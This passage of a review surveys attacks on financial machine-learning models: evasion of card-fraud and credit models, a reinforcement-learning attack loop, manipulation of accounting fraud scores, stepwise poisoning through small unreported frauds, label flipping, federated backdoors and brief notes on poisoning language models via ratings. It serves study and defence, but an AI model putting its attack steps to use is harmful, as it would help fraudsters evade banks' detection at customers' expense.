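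At first, many of the altered applications contained impossible values, such as a yes-or-no field that held neither. With one method, 87% of the changed values were impossible. Cartella and colleagues corrected the values after each step and kept four fields fixed, including age and credit history, and the success rate stayed at 100%. In one case the attack changed only the status of the applicant's current account, and the risk score fell from 0.275 to 0.127. Whether a real applicant could make this change depends on whether the lender checks the account itself. *FraudBench* has since shown that attacks do not succeed this often on every dataset, especially when the attacker controls few of the important fields.

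### Preparing the attack on another model

A fraudster who cannot calculate gradients on the bank's model can calculate them on a surrogate. Fok, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Foe for Fraud*, tested this on 284,807 card payments that Europeans made over two days in 2013, of which 492 were fraudulent. Their surrogate was a logistic regression, a model of the same form as the toy score. They altered each fraud *x* it had caught in one step:

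*x\** = *x* + *ε* × sign(∇*J*)

Here *J* measures the model's error and ∇*J* is its gradient. The formula moves every field by the same amount *ε*, up or down, whichever increases the error. With *ε* set to 2.2, the share of frauds that the logistic regression caught fell from 92% to 56%. Larger values of *ε* had no further effect.

Fok and colleagues took the 36 altered frauds that had evaded the surrogate and tested them on a random forest, a model in which many decision trees vote. Of these, 34 evaded the random forest too, which they report as a transfer rate of 94%. But the test set held about a hundred frauds, so roughly a third of all the frauds evaded both models.

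The 94% figure is a poor guide to what a card thief could do. The two models were trained on the same data, which a thief is unlikely to have, and this probably made their weak spots more alike. The attack also changed all 30 fields. Changing an amount from 19.73 to 17.53 is easy, but 28 of the fields are anonymised mixtures of the original data, and in the published example the attack changed one of these from −0.15 to −2.35. Nobody can make a card payment that sets such a mixture to a chosen value. The experiment is good evidence that different kinds of fraud model can share weak spots, but it does little to show that a fraudster could exploit them.

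Newer models are also vulnerable. *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* (Nassiri, Challa and colleagues, 2026) tested large pre-trained models that classify a record by comparing it with labelled examples supplied at prediction time. Attacks prepared on a surrogate model usually worked better than random changes of the same size, against both these models and boosted trees. The data described network traffic rather than payments, and the attack could change every field.

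### What a fraudster does not know

Lunghi, Simitsis and colleagues (2023) argued in *Adversarial Learning in Real-World Fraud Detection* that standard attacks are poorly suited to fraud detection because they assume knowledge and control that fraudsters lack. Their objections are mostly practical, and one of them worked at Worldline, a large payment company.

A researcher can send an image model thousands of trial images for free, but a fraudster has to test a fraud model by making payments with stolen cards. The cards cost money, and a refused payment may make one unusable. Even an approved payment doesn't prove that the method is safe, because an investigator may still review the payment and block the card the next day. What the fraudster learns also goes out of date as the bank updates the model to reflect changes in customers' habits.

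Features that summarise past transactions cause the fraudster the most trouble. He does not know, for example, how many frauds a particular shop terminal has seen in recent days, although the model may use that number. Even if he knew which feature values the model would accept, he would still have to find a payment that produces them when the bank combines it with the card's history. Lunghi and colleagues consider such payments extremely hard to find, and in some cases none exist.

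A fraudster with an unlimited supply of cards would escape some of these limits, because he could use each card once while he studied the model and finish before the bank updated it. Lunghi and colleagues asked how many cards would make the threat realistic but had no answer. They pointed out that a bank that underestimates the threat stays open to the first fraudster who finds a method, but overestimating it leads the bank to give up accuracy for robustness, which causes false alarms or missed ordinary frauds every day.

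### Learning from approvals and refusals

Lunghi, Molinghen and colleagues (2025), in *FRAUD-RLA*, designed an attack to work within these limits. Earlier attacks on BankSealer, a realistic bank fraud detector, relied on malware that let the thief read the victim's past payments, which is much harder to arrange than stealing a card. FRAUD-RLA doesn't need payment history, training data or a copy of the model. It uses *reinforcement learning*, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn rewards.

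The attack divides the fields of a payment into those the fraudster controls (such as the amount), those he knows but cannot change (such as details of the card) and those he does not know (such as the card's history). The program then repeats the same steps:

1. It receives a stolen card and reads the fields it knows.
2. For the fields it controls, a small neural network proposes a range of likely values, including how the fields should vary together. A payment at a luxury shop can then have a higher amount.
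3. The program draws one set of values from that range and submits the payment.
4. An approval earns a reward of 1 and a refusal earns 0.
5. The program adjusts the network so that values like the approved ones become more likely.

The program cannot practice without risk, because every attempt is a real fraud. It has to balance trying new patterns, which may get cards blocked, against repeating one that already works fairly well.

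The target was either a random forest or a neural network, plus a fixed rule that refused any payment with an extreme value in any field. For comparison, the researchers also ran imitation attacks, which copy the general pattern of honest payments and so need a sample of them. The table shows the average percentage of frauds that passed, counted from the first attempt. All the payments were artificial card payments from a generator that keeps the meaning of each field.

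| Features unknown to the fraudster | Target | First 300 frauds | First 1,000 | First 4,000 | Best imitation attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (he controls every field) | Random forest | 15% | 37% | 75% | 86% |
| None (he controls every field) | Neural network | 72% | 86% | 89% | 90% |
| Customer's history | Random forest | 32% | 57% | 74% | 66% |
| Customer's history | Neural network | 79% | 90% | 92% | 75% |
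| Customer's and terminal's history | Random forest | 24% | 25% | 28% | 26% |
| Customer's and terminal's history | Neural network | 80% | 93% | 97% | 33% |

The last two rows come closest to the position of an ordinary card thief. The forest had caught 82% of unaltered frauds and the network 81%, so a bank that tested them only on past fraud would have had no reason to prefer either. Under attack, the forest's detection rate held up while the network's collapsed. The most likely explanation is that the forest relied more on the two histories, which the attack could not alter, and the network more on the details of the payment itself.

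At these rates, a thief who loses a card with each refusal would lose about 120 cards in 4,000 attempts against the neural network and about 2,880 against the forest. The altered frauds got past the forest 28% of the time, which is not far above the 18% rate for unaltered ones.

Random forests can still be fooled. On the same 2013 card payments that *Foe for Fraud* used, FRAUD-RLA got an average of 64% of its first 4,000 fraudulent payments past a random forest when half the fields were unknown to the attacker and another quarter were fixed. The dataset's fields are anonymised, so the researchers chose at random which ones the attacker could control. This makes the 64% hard to interpret, but the result shows that the forest's resistance in the first test depended on which fields the attacker couldn't change.

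Lunghi and colleagues say that FRAUD-RLA could not be used against a real bank in its current form. It does not handle categorical fields, such as the type of shop, and it assumes that the fraudster gets immediate feedback and can make payments as often as he likes. Half the records in each dataset were fraudulent, whereas at a real bank perhaps one in a thousand is. The experiment also left out boosted trees. It does show that approvals and refusals alone can give an attacker enough to learn from, at least against a model that relies on fields the fraudster sets.

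Lunghi and colleagues do not try to make their attack look natural to a person. They disagree on this with Cartella's team, who steered their attacks away from fields that a human reviewer would check. Investigators look at only a few suspicious card payments, so they will usually not see a fraudulent payment that gets past the automatic checks. Cartella's team studied loan applications, which a lender's staff may well read, so each team is probably right about its own case.

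### Do real attackers compute gradients?

Lunghi's objections are part of a wider dispute about whether laboratory attacks resemble real ones. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) argued in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* that laboratory attacks mostly do not. The group included people from Meta, Norton and the security firm Robust Intelligence, and had access to systems that outside researchers rarely see.

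The researchers argue that criminals use the cheapest method that works, and that simple tricks still work. They searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection that then held more than 1,600 reports, and found 2 results for "evasion" and 6 for "adversarial machine learning". They also examined logs from a commercial system that detects phishing pages, fake websites that steal passwords. In July 2022, the system could not confidently classify 9,174 pages. The researchers went through about 4,600 of these before finding 100 that someone might have altered on purpose. On those pages, criminals had blurred or cropped a company's logo, changed the style of its name or left it out altogether. Phishers have used such tricks for decades, and they require no mathematics.

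The phishing pages are still evasion attacks, but people disagree about how criminals find the changes that work. Apruzzese and colleagues write that, without asking the attacker, nobody can tell from a finished page whether its maker used gradients or an educated guess. In the slides for their 2023 conference talk, they recall that people from industry at a research seminar kept remarking that "Real attackers guess". At the end of the slides, they admit that they cannot yet prove their answer to the question of whether real attackers compute gradients.

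They also argue that researchers attack the wrong target, because a model is only one part of a live system. Facebook filters spam through four layers, which look for automated behaviour, fake or hijacked accounts, unusual activity and forbidden content. A spammer has to pass all four and usually cannot tell which one stopped him. The first layer exists partly to stop the rapid repeated queries that many published attacks depend on. The group reviewed 88 papers from leading security conferences on attacking or defending machine learning, and found that only 20% included experiments on real systems and 89% considered only deep learning. Banks have layers similar to Facebook's, but FRAUD-RLA was tested against a model and one rule, without the payment frequency limits or device checks that a real thief would meet.

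Specialists in neighbouring fields still accept this argument. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), which covers systems that detect intruders in computer networks, repeats that there is no concrete evidence of a real attacker using gradients to evade such a system, and describes simple blind changes as more practical.

An attacker does not need the target's gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) describes an attacker who makes random changes, keeps the best one and repeats. Gradients mainly save effort by showing which changes are worth trying. FRAUD-RLA needs even less information, since it never sees a score. A contest that Apruzzese and colleagues describe also shows that attackers can do without gradients, though it gives less support to the title of their paper. Contestants saw only the detectors'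 scores and had to alter ten phishing pages so that seven detectors would accept them. Four teams got every page past every detector. The winners used 320 queries and a great deal of expertise over 42 days. The fourth team used 9,982 queries, apparently with an automated method and little human work.

A thief can make 9,982 attempts at a phishing detector without losing anything, but making that many card payments would require a huge stock of cards. Whether trial and error is worthwhile therefore depends on how much the thief loses with each refusal, which a bank can influence by blocking cards quickly and limiting repeated attempts. Most published success rates overstate the danger to a bank, as sceptics argue. A bank's model is still worth testing even if real attackers lack access to its gradients, because the attacks that matter for payments do not use them.

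### Evidence from live systems

The phishing pages are the best public evidence that criminals deliberately evade machine learning in use, but there is much less evidence for payments. Cartella and colleagues tested an unnamed fraud detection system in commercial use. They used a surrogate model to alter 44 fraudulent transactions, then submitted them to the system. It gave 35 of them a lower risk score than the originals and accepted 6 (13.6%) without a human check. The success rate against their laboratory model was 100%. The test shows that such attacks could work on a live system in 2021, but the attackers were researchers with suitable training data, and the sample was very small.

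In a more recent study, researchers tested a larger target, Gmail's production malware scanner, which uses a model to identify each file's type and send the file to a suitable specialised detector. They altered malware files so that the model sent them to the wrong detector, which made them more likely to get through. Anyone could prepare this attack in advance because the file-type model was public, whereas banks do not publish their fraud models.

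Some evidence also suggests that ordinary card fraudsters make little effort to fit in. Lunghi and colleagues cite their own earlier work, in which most fraudsters seemed to ignore a cardholder's past behaviour before their first fraud with a new card. In the toy example, a thief who ignored the customer's usual amount would miss his best chance of making the payment look legitimate.

Money launderers have more to lose from a blocked transfer and more time to plan. *Compliance Moral Hazard and the Backfiring Mandate* (2026) models launderers who watch which accounts the authorities freeze, infer the threshold, and respond by splitting transfers, changing their timing, or switching routes and accounts, each at a cost. The paper is theoretical and doesn't document actual launderers' behavior. Splitting is a real and old practice, and American law makes it a crime, called structuring, to break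 up cash transactions to stay below a reporting limit. But that limit is public, so a launderer can stay below it without learning anything about the fraud model.

None of these works documents a criminal group that systematically probed a bank's payment model and adapted to it. Such groups may exist undocumented, since banks have little reason to publish their failures, and a payment that a thief tuned to evade the model leaves the same record as one that got through by luck.

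## Can borrowers and companies manipulate credit and accounting-fraud models?

Loan applicants and companies that prepare their own accounts control more of a model's input than a card thief does. They also have honest reasons to change that input, which makes an attack harder to define.

### Improving, gaming and lying

Three hypothetical borrowers share a lender whose model penalises people for using most of their credit card limits. Ana pays off €3,000 of card debt from her wages. Ben moves the same amount to a shop's instalment plan that is not reported to the credit bureau. Carla leaves her card debt unchanged but states an income of €48,000 when she earns €32,000. The model lowers its risk estimate for all three, but only Ana has become more likely to repay.

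*Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (2019) defines a change as an improvement if it makes the true outcome better, and as gaming if it changes only the prediction. By this definition, Ben and Carla are both gaming. The law treats them differently because Ben's figures are all true, while Carla's false statement is fraud.

*Strategic classification* is the theory of people who adapt to a known scoring rule. Hardt and colleagues set it out in *Strategic Classification* (2015) as a game in which the lender moves first and announces a rule *f*. An applicant with features *x* then chooses the *x′* that maximises

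*b* × *f*(*x′*) − *c*(*x*, *x′*)

Here *f*(*x′*) is 1 for an approval and 0 for a refusal, *b* is what the loan is worth to the applicant, and *c* is again the cost of the change. The lender expects this response and picks the rule that will make the fewest errors once applicants have adapted.

Suppose people with a true score of 600 or more are good risks, and anyone can add up to 40 cosmetic points for less than the loan is worth to them. The lender should then require 640. This keeps out bad risks, but a good borrower with 610 points now has to add 30 cosmetic points to get a loan she already deserved. *PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification* (2020) cites several studies showing that a more accurate rule puts a greater burden on the people being classified and can be less fair.

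The original theory assumed that adapting to a model never changes whether someone will repay. Later work also lets people improve their chances of repaying. In the model of *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (2025), manipulation is worthwhile mainly near the threshold, where a small change is likely to be enough. If improvement is easy, people further away choose it, and if it is very hard, everyone who acts at all manipulates. *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements* (2026) drops the assumption that a lender knows in advance which fields affect repayment and which affect only the score. *Gaming Helps! Learning from Strategic Interactions in Natural Dynamics* (2020) proposes that a lender can also learn from the gaming itself. If applicants who cut their card use to raise their scores default as often as before, the lender can infer that card use predicted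 default without causing it.

Adapting becomes an attack when its purpose is to get a decision that the applicant's real finances don't justify. By that definition, Ben's transfer is a mild, legal evasion attack. The lender can catch Carla by asking for payslips, but checking Ben's figures wouldn't stop him because they are correct. To stop him, the lender needs features that he cannot improve without becoming a safer borrower, and it can find those only by working out what causes people to repay.

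### Which fields an applicant can change

| Field | Usual source | What the applicant can do |
|---|---|---|
| Income, rent, employer | The applicant, sometimes with payslips or bank records | Misstate it |
| Loan size, term, purpose | The applicant | Request a different loan or state another purpose |
| Monthly instalment | The lender's calculation | Change the loan size or term |
| Card balances, share of limits used | Credit bureau | Repay the debt or move it |
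| Past defaults, age of accounts | Credit bureau | Mostly wait |

Researchers disagree about which data an attacker should be allowed to change. In *FraudBench*, Zeng and colleagues let the attacker change income and loan terms but nothing held by a credit bureau. In *Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring*, Niewzwaag, Veth and colleagues (2026) also allowed changes to card balances and the share of card limits used. A borrower can change these by repaying debt, but some of that would be a real improvement in creditworthiness. The experiment counts it all as deception because it assumes that every borrower whose data is altered still defaults.

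Niewzwaag and colleagues used nearly 400,000 loans from Lending Club, an American online lending platform, and tried to make loans that had gone bad look safe. They measured the damage with *AUROC*, the chance that a model ranks a random defaulter as riskier than a random borrower who repaid. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. A white-box attack lowered the AUROC of a logistic regression from 0.904 to 0.862 and the share of defaulters the model flagged from 76% to 65%. An attack that looks for the smallest sufficient change lowered that share further, to 56%. For a transformer, the type of neural network behind language models, the same attack lowered the share to 51%.

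Changes that were small on the attacks' scale could be large in dollars. Niewzwaag and colleagues rescaled each numerical field to run from 0 to 1 and let the two standard attacks move it by up to 0.1. The highest income in the raw data is $8.7 million, so a tenth of the range would be about $870,000. They removed some implausible values before rescaling, but if a few very high incomes remained, the attacks could have raised an ordinary applicant's stated income to several times the real figure. They also note that their attacks don't account for the checks a lender makes.

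### Keeping the application consistent

An altered application also has to add up. For a loan of size *L* over *T* months at a monthly interest rate *r*, the instalment is

*I* = *L* × *r*(1 + *r*)^*T* / ((1 + *r*)^*T* − 1)

If an attack reduces the earlier €10,000 loan to €8,000, the instalment must fall to €266, so *FraudBench* recalculates it after every step. Recalculating works when a formula determines a field's value, but many rules only set limits. For example, a borrower cannot have more open accounts than total accounts.

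Simonetto, Dyrmishi and colleagues (2021), in *A Unified Framework for Adversarial Attack and Defense in Constrained Feature Space*, turned each rule into a penalty that is zero when the application obeys it and grows with the violation. For their Lending Club data, they listed 10 rules that link fields and 19 fields that the applicant cannot change. Their most successful attack starts with copies of one refused application and mixes and randomly changes the fields an applicant controls. It keeps the versions that come closest to having a low risk score, a small change and no broken rules, then repeats the process with those versions.

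The experiment used 4,000 applications. A standard gradient attack produced no valid application that fooled the neural network, and its results no longer fooled the model once they were repaired. Adding the penalties to the gradient attack raised its success rate to 9.85%. The breeding method succeeded against the neural network 97.48% of the time and against a random forest 41.51% of the time.

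The attacker in this test knew the model and all the rules. An outsider may not need to know the rules in advance, since *Constrained Adversarial Perturbation* (2025) describes a way to learn such rules from data. The method also searches for a single set of changes that works on many records. In lending, a dishonest broker could sell those changes to many clients, which seems more plausible than each applicant running a separate attack.

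### Baviskar's credit experiment

Baviskar (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness in Financial Machine Learning*, tested how small changes to input data affect a lender's forecasts as well as its decisions. The experiment used a small neural network and a credit-default dataset. The abstract also mentions fraud data, but the paper only outlines how to extend the method to fraud. The attack could change each field by 0.05 standard deviations, which would be €1,500 if incomes had a standard deviation of €30,000.

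| | Before the attack | Under the stronger attack | Under attack, after adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.735 | 0.658 | 0.666 |
| Accuracy | 81.3% | 74.3% | Not reported |
| Calibration error | 0.045 | 0.081 | About 0.03 |

Calibration error is the average gap between the default rates a model predicts and those that occur. It matters to a lender that uses the model's estimates to set interest rates or reserves, even if the model still ranks applicants fairly well.

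Adversarial training adds attacked records, correctly labelled, to the training data. It brought calibration error below its level before the attack. But AUROC regained only about a tenth of its loss, so the retrained model was almost as bad at telling good borrowers from bad as the original model was under attack. The abstract's claim that adversarial training recovered a substantial part of the lost performance is therefore right for calibration but not for AUROC.

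Baviskar also reports that the attack raised the portfolio's expected loss by about 5%. Expected loss is the predicted probability of default, times the share of the loan lost in a default, times the amount owed, so this rise does not mean that the lender would lose 5% more money. For example, a €10,000 loan with a 10% chance of default and a 60% loss if it happens has an expected loss of €600. If the applicant's lies lower the predicted chance of default to 6%, the calculated loss falls to €360 while the true one stays at €600. Successful fraud therefore lowers the calculated loss, but it rose in the experiment because the attack pushed predictions in whichever direction was wrong and made many good borrowers look risky.

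### Are models easier to fool in bad times?

*Conditional Adversarial Fragility in Financial Machine Learning under Macroeconomic Stress* (Baviskar, 2025), a second paper by the same researcher, reports that attacks do about twice as much damage when the economy is under stress. It groups Lending Club loans from 2014 and 2015 by the VIX, an index of how much investors expect American share prices to swing. Loans from days with a VIX below 15 counted as calm, and loans from days with a VIX above 20 counted as stressed. Each group had its own boosted-tree model, and the attack could change fields by 0.1. AUROC fell by 0.045 in the calm group and by 0.088 in the stressed group, a ratio of 1.97.

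Other results in the paper show the opposite pattern. Accuracy fell by 40 percentage points in calm periods and 38 in stressed ones, and calculated expected loss also rose slightly more in calm periods. The two models were trained on different loans, 166,027 from calm periods and 100,976 from stressed ones, so the difference in AUROC may come from the training data rather than the economy. The United States also had no recession in those years.

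The figures are also hard to believe. Before the attack, both models had an AUROC of 1.0000, whereas Simonetto and colleagues reached 0.72 on data from the same lender. Nobody can predict defaults perfectly from an application, so the data probably contained something recorded later, such as repayments. The paper also reports that the calm model missed only 4.3% of defaults when it flagged the riskiest 5% of loans. But 17.4% of the loans defaulted, so the flagged loans could include at most 29% of the defaults, and the model must have missed at least 71%. Stress could plausibly make models easier to fool, since more applicants may then be close to the threshold, but this study is not good evidence that it does.

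Both experiments assume an unusually strong attacker, who has the model's gradients in the first and estimates them in the second by changing each field slightly and reading the exact score. A real applicant, like a card thief, sees little more than an approval or a refusal, and cannot apply hundreds of times unnoticed. Neither attack keeps related fields consistent. Both also alter every record in the test, as if all of a bank's customers were cheating at once.

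### Company accounts

It is much more reasonable to assume that a company knows the model used to check its accounts, because investors and regulators often screen for fraud with published formulas. The company also supplies every number. In *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks on Financial Reporting via Maximum Violated Multi-Objective Attack* (2025), Raff, Benaroch and colleagues tested whether a company could raise its earnings per share and lower its fraud score in the same annual report. The team included two certified accountants and worked with a lawyer.

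The fraud score was the *M-score*, a weighted sum of eight ratios, most of which compare this year's accounts with last year's. A score above −1.78 suggests that the company has manipulated its earnings. The largest weight, 4.679, applies to profit not received as cash, divided by total assets. Invented sales add profit but no cash, so if a company invents profit equal to 5% of its assets, this term alone adds 0.23 to the score. This makes it harder to inflate profit while keeping the fraud score low.

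The attack changes figures in pairs, so that the accounts still balance. An invented sale also adds to the money that customers owe. Calling a repair bill a purchase of equipment removes an expense and adds an asset, and the totals above them change to match. Some shifts of this kind begin as legal choices about how to present a result and become fraud when a company pushes them too far. The program then repeats four steps:

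1. It measures how far each goal has moved from the original report, on a logarithmic scale so that big swings in earnings do not drown out small ones in the M-score.
2. It gives most weight to the goal that is doing worse.
3. It moves the figures slightly in the direction that helps most.
4. It pulls back any figure that has changed by more than the permitted percentage.

Raff and colleagues ran it on 979 annual reports from 402 American companies with confirmed fraud.

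| Largest change to any basic figure | Reports where both goals succeeded | Average change in M-score | Average change in earnings per share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 49% | −9% | +33% |
| 10% | 61% | −12% | +43% |
| 20% | 66% | −14% | +52% |
| 40% | 64% | −16% | +58% |

An attack that averaged the two goals succeeded in at most 4% of reports. The new method also did fairly well against a second fraud formula it had not targeted. With a 20% limit, it improved earnings and both fraud scores in 37% of reports. Adding the second formula as a goal raised that share to 62%.

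According to the abstract, a company could inflate its earnings by 100–200% in about half of cases, well above the averages in the table. Part of the gap arises because Raff and colleagues measure change by dividing the difference between the old and new figures by their average size. A company that turns any loss into any profit therefore scores exactly 200%, even if it goes from losing a cent per share to earning one. For a company that was already profitable, 58% on this scale equals a conventional percentage increase of about 81%.

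Success also required only a lower M-score, so a company that went from −1.50 to −1.60 counted even though the formula would still flag it. The experiment shows that the two goals are compatible in many reports, but not how many companies would avoid being flagged.

The attack also doesn't produce any of the evidence behind the numbers. Raff and colleagues point out that audits, journalists and meetings with investors remain as checks. An auditor who writes to customers to confirm what they owe can expose invented sales, and loan contracts show when debts fall due. False stock figures are harder to expose, because even honest companies often miscount their stock. Moving a cost from production to administration may be hardest to challenge, since the expense is real and only its label is wrong. Banks that lend to small businesses have less protection, because many of those businesses have no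 auditor.

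## Can a financial model be corrupted in training or copied by querying it?

When a fraudulent payment gets past a bank's detection model, the bank can lose the money. Unless someone disputes the payment, the bank may also label it legitimate and train the next version of the model on it.

### How a payment gets its label

Fraud labels come from investigators' verdicts and customers' complaints. Some complaints lead to a *chargeback*, in which the bank takes the money back from the merchant's bank through the card network. Nearly all other transactions count as honest because nobody has complained about them.

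A thief can exploit that default by keeping the amounts small, picking victims who seldom read their statements, or striking so soon before the bank retrains its model that the complaint comes too late. If he has opened several accounts under false names, he can move his own money between them in the pattern he later wants to use, and nobody will complain.

A customer who disputes a purchase she really made may get a refund, and the bank then records an honest payment as fraud. Enough such disputes against one shop could teach the model to block the shop's real customers.

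### Small frauds that make room for larger ones

Gradual poisoning works through the bank's own routine:

1. The thief gets into a customer's account and studies her past payments.
2. He sends a fraudulent payment that is small and ordinary enough to pass.
3. Nobody objects, so the bank records it as honest.
4. The bank retrains the model, which now finds such payments a little less suspicious.
5. He sends a somewhat larger one, and the bank records that as honest too.

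Some of the thief's gain requires no retraining. In the earlier toy score, the risk depends on the amount divided by the customer's usual amount, and every fraud that passes raises the usual amount. Suppose the bank averages her ten earlier payments of €100 with whatever has passed since. In the first week, the thief can send €310 to his own account. A week later, the payee is no longer new and the average is €119, so he can send €595, then €790 the following week and €1,030 the week after that. Retraining can also lower the weights in the formula, which helps him against every other customer as well.

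Paladini, Monti and colleagues at the Politecnico di Milano tested this kind of attack in *Fraud Detection Under Siege* (2023). They took about 470,000 real transfers from an Italian bank, added frauds, most of them artificial, and simulated two months of attacks on 30 customers. The simulated bank retrained its model every one or two weeks. The attacker could read the victims' accounts and pay from them. He tested each planned fraud on a surrogate model trained on older data from the same bank and lowered the amount until the surrogate classified the payment as legitimate. If the amount became too small to be worth stealing, he gave up.

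The table shows the average total stolen when the attacker was at his greediest and the bank retrained its model every two weeks. The defence in the last two columns adds artificial frauds to the training data.

| Model | No knowledge of the model | Full knowledge | No knowledge, with defence | Full knowledge, with defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | €65,107 | €347,093 | €4,330 | €126,509 |
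| Boosted trees | €264,530 | €468,046 | €0 | €146,059 |
| Neural network | €273,443 | €488,120 | €151,071 | €374,888 |
| Logistic regression | €238,913 | €871,092 | €36,243 | €360,892 |
| Support vector machine (also a weighted sum of fields) | €349,876 | €1,029,231 | €30,637 | €161,967 |

The largest sums are hard to believe because the simulated customers never complain, and the bank protects a victim only once the model flags a payment. An attacker who stole €1,029,231 from 30 people would take over €34,000 from each on average, and few people would overlook that for two months. Even the attacker with "no knowledge" had data from the same bank and computed his features the way the bank did. On the other hand, the models were unusually strict, flagging between 4% and 9% of honest transfers. Few banks could tolerate that many false positives, and a more lenient model would probably have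 missed more of the frauds.

It is also unclear how much of the theft was due to poisoning. Paladini and colleagues did not run the same attack on a model that never retrained, so the thefts may have grown mainly because the victims' averages rose. Weekly and fortnightly retraining mostly gave similar results, which fits that explanation. Against the neural network, however, an attacker with full knowledge stole almost twice as much when the bank retrained weekly as when it retrained fortnightly.

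Ventura's Milan master's thesis, *Improving Poisoning Attacks against Banking Fraud Detection Systems*, reports even larger thefts. Ventura gave the attacker full knowledge and 15 victims. The attacker stole between about €975,000 and more than €2.5 million through domestic transfers, but only about €70,000 to €175,000 through foreign transfers, which look more suspicious.

A bank may see little sign of a slow attack on its training data until late. Zeng and colleagues describe an experiment on artificial data in which the attacker added a few bad records in each round of retraining. The model misclassified 0.73% of cases after ten rounds and 30% after fifteen.

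### Changing the labels directly

An attacker who can edit the training data can corrupt a fraud model directly, without waiting for small frauds to pass. In *Detecting and Preventing Data Poisoning Attacks on AI Models*, Kure, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) flipped 5% of the labels in a dataset of a million insurance claims and trained a random forest on the result. The share of frauds the model caught, its *recall*, fell from 88% to 47%. Its *precision*, the share of flagged claims that were fraudulent, fell from 79% to 38%.

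Other figures in the paper don't fit these. The recall, precision and false-positive rate before the attack imply that about 2% of the claims were fraudulent. With so few frauds, the poisoned model's accuracy should have been about 96%, but the paper gives 74.5%. The paper is also inconsistent about which labels were flipped. One passage says 5% of the fraud labels, which would be only about 1,000 claims, while another says 5% of both kinds, which would mark some 49,000 honest claims as fraud, more than twice the number of real frauds. The workflow also lists the poisoning before the split into training and test data, so wrong labels may have distorted the test results as well. Flipped labels surely do harm a fraud model, but the 47% figure is too unreliable to use for planning. The abstract's claim that defences restored 15–20% of accuracy is unreliable too, since the paper reports no experiment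 on them.

The best-known trading experiment is in *Investigating machine learning attacks on financial time series models* (Gallagher, Pitropakis and colleagues, 2022). The researchers trained a neural network on Google's daily share price to choose between buying and selling. They ran the training data through a trading simulation, picked the 10% of cases that performed worst, and swapped the "buy" and "sell" labels on them. Training on the altered data turned a simulated profit of $2,748 into a loss of $915. The model's accuracy fell only slightly, because accuracy counts every wrong trade equally, however much money it loses. The test covered only one company's shares, and the attacker needed access to the training data.

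A later paper, *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* (2026), designs poisoned records that do damage but are harder to spot. These records got past existing defences for models that predict a quantity, such as a price, and some defences left the model performing worse than it would have with none.

### Models that several banks train together

*Federated learning* lets banks train a shared model without pooling their customers' data. A coordinator sends the current model to every bank. Each bank trains it on its own customers' data and returns only the changes to the model's weights. The coordinator averages the changes, updates the model and starts the next round. The method appeals to banks fighting money laundering, since launderers spread their transfers over several banks and no single bank sees the whole pattern.

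The coordinator sees the numbers in each update but not the payments behind them. Zeng and colleagues explain that privacy and confidentiality rules forbid it to inspect the underlying data. It therefore can't tell whether a member has unusual customers or has invented them.

Suppose four honest banks propose to change one weight by 0.1, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.3, an average of 0.2. A dishonest fifth bank sends 5.0 and pulls the average up to 1.16. The coordinator can drop the highest and lowest values before averaging, which brings the result down to 0.23. But the dishonest bank can get that same result every round by sending 0.3, a value that an honest bank also proposed. The survey lists attacks that work this way, some of which push in a consistent direction over many rounds while others copy the statistics of honest updates. A stricter filter would also reject updates from honest banks with unusual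 customers, such as one that lends mainly to farmers.

A member can also plant a *backdoor*, a hidden rule that applies only when an input contains a chosen trigger. The member trains on records that are all labelled honest and share a rare combination of values, until the shared model learns to pass any payment with that combination. Tests on ordinary payments, which lack the trigger, will not reveal the rule. The trigger must use fields the criminal can set later, such as amount and time.

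Some of the clearest evidence on backdoors comes from a face-recognition experiment described in the survey, in which small marks on a few training images gave the attacker nearly 100% success and left ordinary accuracy almost unchanged. Help Net Security's *How data manipulation could be used to trick fraud detection algorithms* reports on a test with an online shop's fraud model. In that test, complex models were more vulnerable to backdoors, while simple models were more vulnerable to attacks that made them useless for everyone.

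### Which defences catch poisoned data?

*Label Sanitization against Label Flipping Poisoning Attacks* (Paudice, Muñoz-González and Lupu, 2018) proposed finding suspicious training records and relabelling them, for example by comparing each record with those most similar to it. This suits randomly flipped labels, but a fraud made to resemble honest payments will be compared with honest payments and keep its false label. A correctly labelled fraud of the same kind would have a different label from the records most similar to it, so the method might relabel it as honest, which is what the attacker wants.

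*Associative Poisoning to Generative Machine Learning* (2025) describes another defence, which removes training records that lower the model's accuracy. It needs test data that the bank can trust. It would probably have missed much of the trading attack, which hardly affected accuracy, and a slow attack may do too little harm in any one round to detect.

The Milan group's defence starts from real, legitimate transfers. It keeps the amount and time, which a thief can imitate, and changes details he usually can't, such as the recipient and the internet connection. It labels the altered transfers as fraud and retrains the model on those it would currently pass. This worked far better than the two existing defences the group tried, but it raised false positives by 13% to 83%, depending on the model. In one setting, a sixth system, which combined a random forest with a detector of unusual payments,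 lost 32% more money with the defence than without it. The defence also assumes that the original data is clean, and it was less effective against later payments once a first fraud had passed.

A bank can also change how it collects labels. Waiting a few months before training on a payment gives customers time to report fraud, but the model then learns about new kinds of fraud later. Checking a random sample of approved payments finds frauds that nobody has reported. If one payment in a thousand is fraudulent and the bank catches 80% of those, as in the earlier example, about one approved payment in 5,000 is fraudulent, so finding each one takes a great deal of staff time.

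Work on language models that learn from users' ratings suggests another check. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) recommends recording who submits feedback and how fast, and looking for sudden shifts, such as a 400% jump in top ratings from one region. Banks could monitor disputes the same way, though a patient attacker would avoid triggering an alert. Adding honest data may not help much, because in *LLM Hypnosis* (2025) the attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned ratings rather than their share. In that study, 100 poisoned ratings were enough for a measurable effect, but that number may not apply to fraud models, which learn differently.

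### How many queries does a copy need?

The toy fraud score contains five numbers: a constant and four weights. If the bank returned exact scores, an attacker could work out all five from five well-chosen queries, because each query would give one equation in the five unknowns.

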